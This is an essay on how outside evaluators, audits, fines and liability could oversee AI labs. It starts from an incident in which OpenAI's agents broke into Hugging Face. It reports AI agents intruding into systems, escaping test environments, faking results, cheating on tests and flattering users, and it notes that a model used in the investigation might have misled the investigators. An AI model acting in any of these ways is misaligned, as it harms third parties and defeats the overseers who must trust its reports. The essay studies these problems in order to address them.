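After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit shows how much outside evaluators can learn under conditions set by the company, and where those conditions limit them.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the investigation. These credits are a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, because they went into the work and not to METR's staff. But METR still needs companies to keep inviting it in, and it wrote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage them. It admits that this affected "judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Factory auditors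 in Gujarat had much the same worry about losing clients. Assigning evaluators at random would remove this worry, because a company could not avoid a strict evaluator by choosing not to invite it back.

OpenAI also chose the first set of evidence. It searched its records for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied many more, for a total of about 1,300. To check for gaps themselves, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not held back a large part of the record, although the list of messages also came from OpenAI.

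Much else depended on OpenAI. The investigators could question its researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth, but could not search its systems. They also could not run the unreleased model that had led the attack, and OpenAI says it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. METR acknowledges it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

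OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, METR could describe these terms and tell readers whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed removals. METR said it had not. Readers have to trust METR on this, but a company that cut a damaging finding would have risked METR telling readers about it.

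METR had called for broader access before it agreed these terms with OpenAI. It had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, it wanted independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder.

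### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it again, and send all the findings to an independent committee of its board.

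The accord at first had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

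The board committee could be the most useful part. Wells Fargo's directors learned of only one in eleven dismissals because executives controlled what they were told. An auditor who reports straight to directors can go around those executives. But a company that hires its own auditor chooses and pays it, as companies in Gujarat did before the reform. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then assess them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

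Such an auditor might not help the engineer either. The accord covers dangerous capabilities and the controls on them, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without looking at an advertised coding score.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The task force that oversees it has no legal authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force may let the industry write its own safety standards through a body the industry sets up (Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). If that body assigned evaluators at random and paid them from members' fees, it would meet two of Gujarat's conditions. But the companies it oversaw would also run it, so somebody else would have to do the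 rechecking.

### What the European Commission can inspect

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model without the company's invitation, either itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

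These terms are closer to Gujarat's than the accord's are, because the company can neither choose nor drop the evaluator. A company that refuses also risks a fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is probably more than most companies would lose by correcting one inflated score.

However, these are powers to investigate particular companies, not a schedule of regular or random checks, so a lab that has given no cause for suspicion may never be checked. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the Commission might struggle to apply the Act to a similar case unless the research fed into a product on sale.

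### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator who arrives after an incident sees what the company has kept. One who works in the lab every day could read the training logs as engineers produce them and attend the meeting where executives discuss a launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed such access. But it is less useful if staff are afraid to talk. Some may be afraid because OpenAI dismissed the employee who was METR's contact, even if, as the company says, speaking up was not the reason.

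The American government took a smaller step in May 2026, when it announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Government testers do not depend on a lab's fees, but the lab can still withdraw from a voluntary agreement. Testing before release also starts late, when the lab has already paid for the training and may have announced a release date.

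The Wells Fargo case shows that assigning examiners to a company is not enough. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners assigned to the bank throughout the years of fake accounts. The agency's own review, published in 2017, found that the examiners had asked Carrie Tolstedt in 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales incentives. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, and the agency found no record that the examiners had investigated further. They had access and authority, but nobody repeated their work to see what they had missed. Rotating evaluators among labs, and having a second team recheck a random sample of their findings, would make the evaluators less likely to grow comfortable with a company's explanations.

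### Security, trade secrets and cost

Labs have good reason to limit outside access, because each additional person who can reach a powerful model is someone a thief or a foreign government could bribe or hack. Having evaluators work on the lab's premises reduces this risk, since they can read sensitive material without taking a copy home. A lab that trusts thousands of its own employees also has difficulty arguing that three more vetted people are too many. However, evaluators who work on site rely on the lab's computers and tools, as METR did. To reduce this reliance, a lab could let them bring their own software, or a different company's model, into the secured building.

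Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. A lab's training methods may be worth billions, and competitors would read a public report closely. But evaluators could protect those secrets and still report their findings by writing a full version for a regulator and the board, and a shorter one for the public. OpenAI had final approval over the non-public details in METR's report, so the company with the most to hide decided what counted as secret. When a lab and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, a third party could decide instead.

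Trump raised a related objection when he said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. METR's experience partly supports him, since its investigators needed OpenAI's help and an AI model to get through the data. They still reconstructed most of what the agents had done in six days. The shortage of people who can do this work is a bigger obstacle to random assignment, which accomplishes little if only two organizations are qualified.

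Desai worries that small developers could not afford an expensive audit. A pool financed in proportion to revenue would put most of the bill on the largest labs. Suppose six of them each paid in $10 million a year and a thorough investigation cost $2 million. The pool could pay for 30 investigations a year, or 27 if rechecking a tenth of the work added $200,000 to each, as it might. For problems in products on sale, outsiders can often do the first test far more cheaply. The road tests that led to Volkswagen's confession cost the ICCT less than $70,000.

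## Changing what companies and executives gain or lose

Outside tests raise the chance that a company gets caught. Boards and governments can also change what it gains by hiding a problem and what it loses by admitting it or getting caught. Wells Fargo and its regulators tried several such measures after the fake-accounts scandal.

### Ending the sales goals

On 13 September 2016 Wells Fargo announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches. In January 2017 it introduced a bonus scheme that focused on customer service instead of sales. A manager whose pay no longer depends on the number of accounts loses much less by admitting that many are empty.

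Wells Fargo's directors considered ending sales goals the only definitive remedy. But account quality had been recovering since 2013, and allegations of misconduct had been falling steadily, while the goals were still in force. The recovery in account quality was nearly complete when the bank announced in September 2016 that it would end the goals, so that decision cannot have caused it. In those years the bank also slowed the growth of its goals and put more effort into catching bad sales, and journalists began asking questions. Any of these may have helped.

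Ending the sales goals may still have made the recovery last, because bankers then had little reason to open fake accounts even when nobody was checking. While the goals were in place, quality depended on constant policing, which managers had already paused once. The directors published their findings only three months after the new bonus scheme began, too soon to measure its effect.

The new scheme also has a metric that staff can game. Bankers had already falsified customers' phone numbers to protect their survey scores, and a bonus for customer service gives them another reason to do it.

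An AI lab cannot abolish its metrics, because a model that learns by trial and error needs a reward, but it can stop launching models on the strength of good metrics alone. In 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. Under that rule, the testers who thought the update felt off could have stopped it.

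OpenAI did not say how strong such doubts must be, and it judges for itself whether it has kept the promise. Its later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that it has, because that model had failed safety tests, which could block a launch under the old rules too. A model with excellent scores that makes experienced testers uneasy would be a better test of the promise. OpenAI was still pursuing growth in daily users months after making it.

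### Taking back executives' pay

Wells Fargo's board took more than $180 million from senior leaders through forfeitures, clawbacks and pay adjustments. About $69 million came from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches (Wells Fargo, 2017). About $60 million of this was the pair's unvested shares, and another $47 million was Tolstedt's stock options. A company can cancel such pay without having to recover money that an executive may have spent, so a clawback policy works best when the company defers bonuses.

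The board acted after the scandal became public, so the case cannot show whether the prospect of losing the money would have changed Tolstedt's behaviour. Researchers have looked for that effect at companies that adopted clawback policies in advance. These policies usually apply when a company restates its accounts, formally correcting figures it has already published. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues, found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting clawback policies.

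Restatements may fall under a clawback policy because executives make fewer errors or because they admit fewer. Suppose an executive received a $200,000 bonus last year and now finds that the figures behind it were wrong. Without a clawback, she can correct them and keep the bonus, but with one, she loses all $200,000 if she corrects them. If she says nothing and the error has a 50 percent chance of coming out, she loses $100,000 on average. The policy discourages her from inflating the figures in the first place, but once she has been paid, it gives her a reason to hide the mistake. A board could remove that reason by letting an executive who reports an error promptly keep more than half of the bonus.

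Two studies suggest that executives respond this way. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, gave finance executives a hypothetical restatement that would cost them pay. When they faced a weaker auditor, those with more of their pay in incentives were less willing to agree to the restatement. A stronger auditor reduced this effect.

A company must issue a restatement if an error was material, or big enough to matter to investors, but it can correct a smaller one through a quieter "revision". Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, found that 29 percent of revisions met at least one common test of materiality. Companies were 15 to 29 percent more likely to report these suspect revisions when a restatement would have triggered a clawback of executive pay. Investors seem to care less about the label than executives do. An earlier version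 of the study, summarized in Thompson's CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), found no significant difference in how share prices reacted to the two kinds of correction after accounting for the size of the error.

Executives can also switch to a kind of gaming that a clawback policy does not cover. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that had not. Managers under a clawback policy did less accounting manipulation, such as making optimistic estimates of bad debts. But they more often raised profits by cutting spending in areas such as research, which can damage a company without breaking any accounting rule. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Companies that made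 these cuts became more profitable for a while, but the gain had disappeared after three years.

These studies cover voluntary policies. The SEC has since made clawback policies compulsory for listed companies, and the early signs are better. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025), newly affected companies hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. They did not raise chief executives' pay to offset the risk of clawbacks, though critics had predicted they would. Only a handful of companies have reported clawbacks so far, including the retailer Macy's, which recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs. Errors often take years to surface, so it is too early to say whether misreporting has fallen.

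The SEC's rule would rarely apply to an executive who advertised a gamed benchmark score, because it covers only listed companies that restate their accounts, and a lab can correct a benchmark score without a restatement. A lab's board could adopt a broader policy requiring executives to return their launch bonuses if independent tests showed that an advertised score depended on cheating.

### Making executives personally liable

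The best evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century New England. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose than those who married earlier, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared the two groups between 1867 and 1880 in *For Richer, For Poorer*. The protected bankers took more risk. Their banks' ratio of loans and securities to shareholders' capital was 7 to 10 percentage points higher, according to VoxEU.

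Protected bankers were also more likely to break lending rules and to "evergreen" loans, which means lending more to a borrower who cannot repay so that the old loan still looks sound. Evergreening hides bad loans, so this is some evidence that liability affects concealment as well as risk-taking. The effect was strongest among bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, as we would expect if the wife's property explained it.

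Those bankers stood to lose their own money if the bank failed, whether or not anyone could prove misconduct. Modern executives usually face penalties only if someone can show what they knew or failed to do, which may take many years. The three Wells Fargo executives who contested their cases avoided almost all their penalties. Tolstedt, who pleaded guilty, agreed to pay a $17 million civil penalty, according to the Justice Department. Banking Dive reported that she was the only executive to face prison over the scandal and received six months of home confinement and three years of probation. Her judge said that holding more people accountable would do more to deter others.

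Britain has tried to make it easier to establish who was responsible. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had to have a written statement of their duties and take reasonable steps to carry them out. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, surveyed firms and managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and 94 percent of the senior managers who took part said the regime had improved behaviour. But people are likely to speak well of a regime when their own regulator asks about it, and the PRA could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts.

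Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or worked under it. The interviewees agreed that record-keeping and accountability had improved but were divided about whether the culture had.

Better records would be useful at an AI lab. Months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, outsiders were still asking who had authorized it. If one named executive had to decide which evaluation findings went to the board, investigators would know whom to ask, and the executive would have a reason to record what staff reported.

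### Volkswagen's fines and Wells Fargo's growth limit

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay American authorities $4.3 billion: a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The US Department of Justice valued two earlier settlements, over the cars on the road and the environmental harm, at $14.7 billion and $1 billion. Together these come to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars, far more than Volkswagen can have earned by selling them.

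A penalty of this size deters only people who expect it early enough. By the time Volkswagen's engineers warned a supervisor about fines in 2014, the company had already sold most of the cars. But the settlement made a repeat easier to catch by requiring Volkswagen to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

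Wells Fargo's heaviest penalty was a limit on its growth. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred it from exceeding its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Federal Reserve explained in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that it imposed the limit because the bank had pursued growth without controlling its risks, and because serious problems had not reached the board. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, but it had to improve its governance and risk management before the limit would be lifted. It also agreed to replace four directors.

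Executives expected to finish the work in about a year, but it took more than seven. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large American banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent in that time, while Wells Fargo hardly grew. Levitt (2025), in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, put the missed profits at roughly $36 billion, nearly 200 times the $185 million the bank paid in its 2016 settlement. That estimate assumes Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown in line with its main rivals, which is uncertain for a bank in the middle of a scandal.

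The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after it reviewed Wells Fargo's repairs and an outside assessment of them and concluded that the bank had met the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The limit gave Wells Fargo a reason to look for problems. An internal audit can cost a company money by producing evidence for prosecutors, as Jennifer Arlen showed, but Wells Fargo could not grow again until it had found and fixed its weaknesses. The bank hired thousands of people to oversee risks and checked thousands of procedures for gaps. A branch manager had discovered one gap after finding a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. Internal panels scored each repair from 1 to 100 and made executives redo those that scored too low. Executives could have gamed those scores too, which is a good reason for the outside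 review.

The limit had two weaknesses as a penalty. First, nobody had planned its size, and officials at the Federal Reserve did not expect it to last so long. Second, experts underestimated it, which made it a poor deterrent at first. In the months after the Federal Reserve imposed it, more stock analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them. Banks fear such a limit now. When the head of Citigroup gave a vague answer in 2024 about whether her bank was under a secret one, its shares fell 5 percent before she clarified that it was not.

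It also hurt customers. During the pandemic, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of emergency government loans for small businesses. The Federal Reserve soon relaxed the limit for these loans, but Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million by the time the first $349 billion ran out.

### What an AI company could lose

For a large AI company, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If honest disclosure would delay a launch by several months, the maximum fine could easily be smaller than the profit from staying silent. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a small start-up.

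The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Such a restriction is closer to the limit on Wells Fargo's growth, because the cost rises with the model's sales and with the time the company takes to fix the problem.

Members of the US Congress have drafted a SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under such a law, OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face for the break-in. But this liability depends on harm to third parties, so it would do little for a customer who overpaid for a model with an inflated score. The bill is only a discussion draft, and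 most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

State governments are already using older laws against OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. These cases could affect suppression because they concern whether a company's public claims matched how its product behaved. Internal test results would be obvious evidence, so other labs may become more careful about their claims or more reluctant to run the tests.

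Whether a harsher penalty discourages testing depends on which penalty rises. Suppose a lab has published a safety test result, and there is a 20 percent chance that its model cheated on the test. A cheap check would show whether it did. Correcting a false result would cost the lab $50 million in sales, and a regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering one that the lab leaves uncorrected.

| Fine if the lab never checked | Fine if the lab knew | Expected cost of not checking | Expected cost of checking | What the lab does |
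|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $6 million | $6 million | Has no financial reason to avoid checking, but hides a bad result |
| $100 million | $600 million | $6 million | $10 million | Does not check |
| $200 million | $600 million | $12 million | $10 million | Checks and corrects a bad result |

In the second row, the fine is large enough that a lab would correct the result if it knew about the cheating, so the lab prefers not to know. Raising the fine for not checking solves the problem. The AI Act partly does this by requiring evaluations of powerful models, but the requirement does not cover every advertised coding score.

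Companies in the United States have another reason to test their AI systems for cheating. Debevoise reports that federal prosecutors assessing a company's compliance must now ask what controls it has for testing and monitoring its AI systems, and a lab that had never looked for cheating would have little to show them.

### The race to confess

Reducing penalties for companies that confess works best against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. American antitrust authorities are lenient with companies that confess early, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

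Suppose two companies fix prices, and the first to confess pays nothing. Each expects to earn another $30 million if both stay silent, but there is a 20 percent chance that investigators will discover the cartel on their own and fine each company $100 million. If each company were certain of the other's silence, staying silent would be worth $30 million minus an expected fine of $20 million, or $10 million, and neither would confess. But if one company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will confess, its expected profit falls to $24 million and its expected fine rises to $36 million, so staying silent loses it $12 million on average. Confessing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 9 percent. Each company also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to confess quickly.

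In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) inferred the effect of leniency from cartels that the American authorities had exposed, because nobody can count those that remain secret. Miller modelled how cartels form and break up, and applied the model to every indictment and similar charge over 20 years, a period that included the government's 1993 revision of its leniency programme for companies. Discoveries should jump when the revised programme begins if leniency helps investigators find cartels, and later fall if it also stops new ones from forming, because fewer are left to find. The data were consistent with both effects. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, so the evidence for deterrence is less direct than the evidence for detection.

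Higher fines do not always strengthen deterrence. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled offenders who spend more money on avoiding detection when punishment becomes tougher. In their model, a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers more, but only where a leniency programme is in force.

A company that games a metric alone has no accomplice who could expose it. With the same figures, it gains $10 million by staying silent and nothing by confessing, even if confession carries no penalty, so it stays silent. An employee is the person most likely to expose it. The Justice Department programme that pays employees for new information also rewards companies that confess, so both have a reason to report first. A company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can normally expect to avoid prosecution if it meets the programme's other conditions.

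The company can still qualify if the employee reaches the department first, so it has less reason to hurry than a member of a cartel. The deadline starts only when someone complains internally, which frightened employees may never do. The programme deals with crimes, and an inflated benchmark score may not be a crime. Debevoise notes that federal enforcement has generally weakened under the current administration, and a company has less reason to seek leniency for something prosecutors are unlikely to pursue.

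When two companies hold the same evidence, a regulator could create a closer equivalent of the race between cartel members to confess first. For example, the vendor of a customer support agent and the retailer that uses it may both suspect that many closed tickets were never resolved. If the first to report this paid nothing and the other had to compensate the shoppers, neither could rely on the other to keep quiet. When a lab finds cheating in its own training logs, no other company has the evidence, so only its staff might report it.
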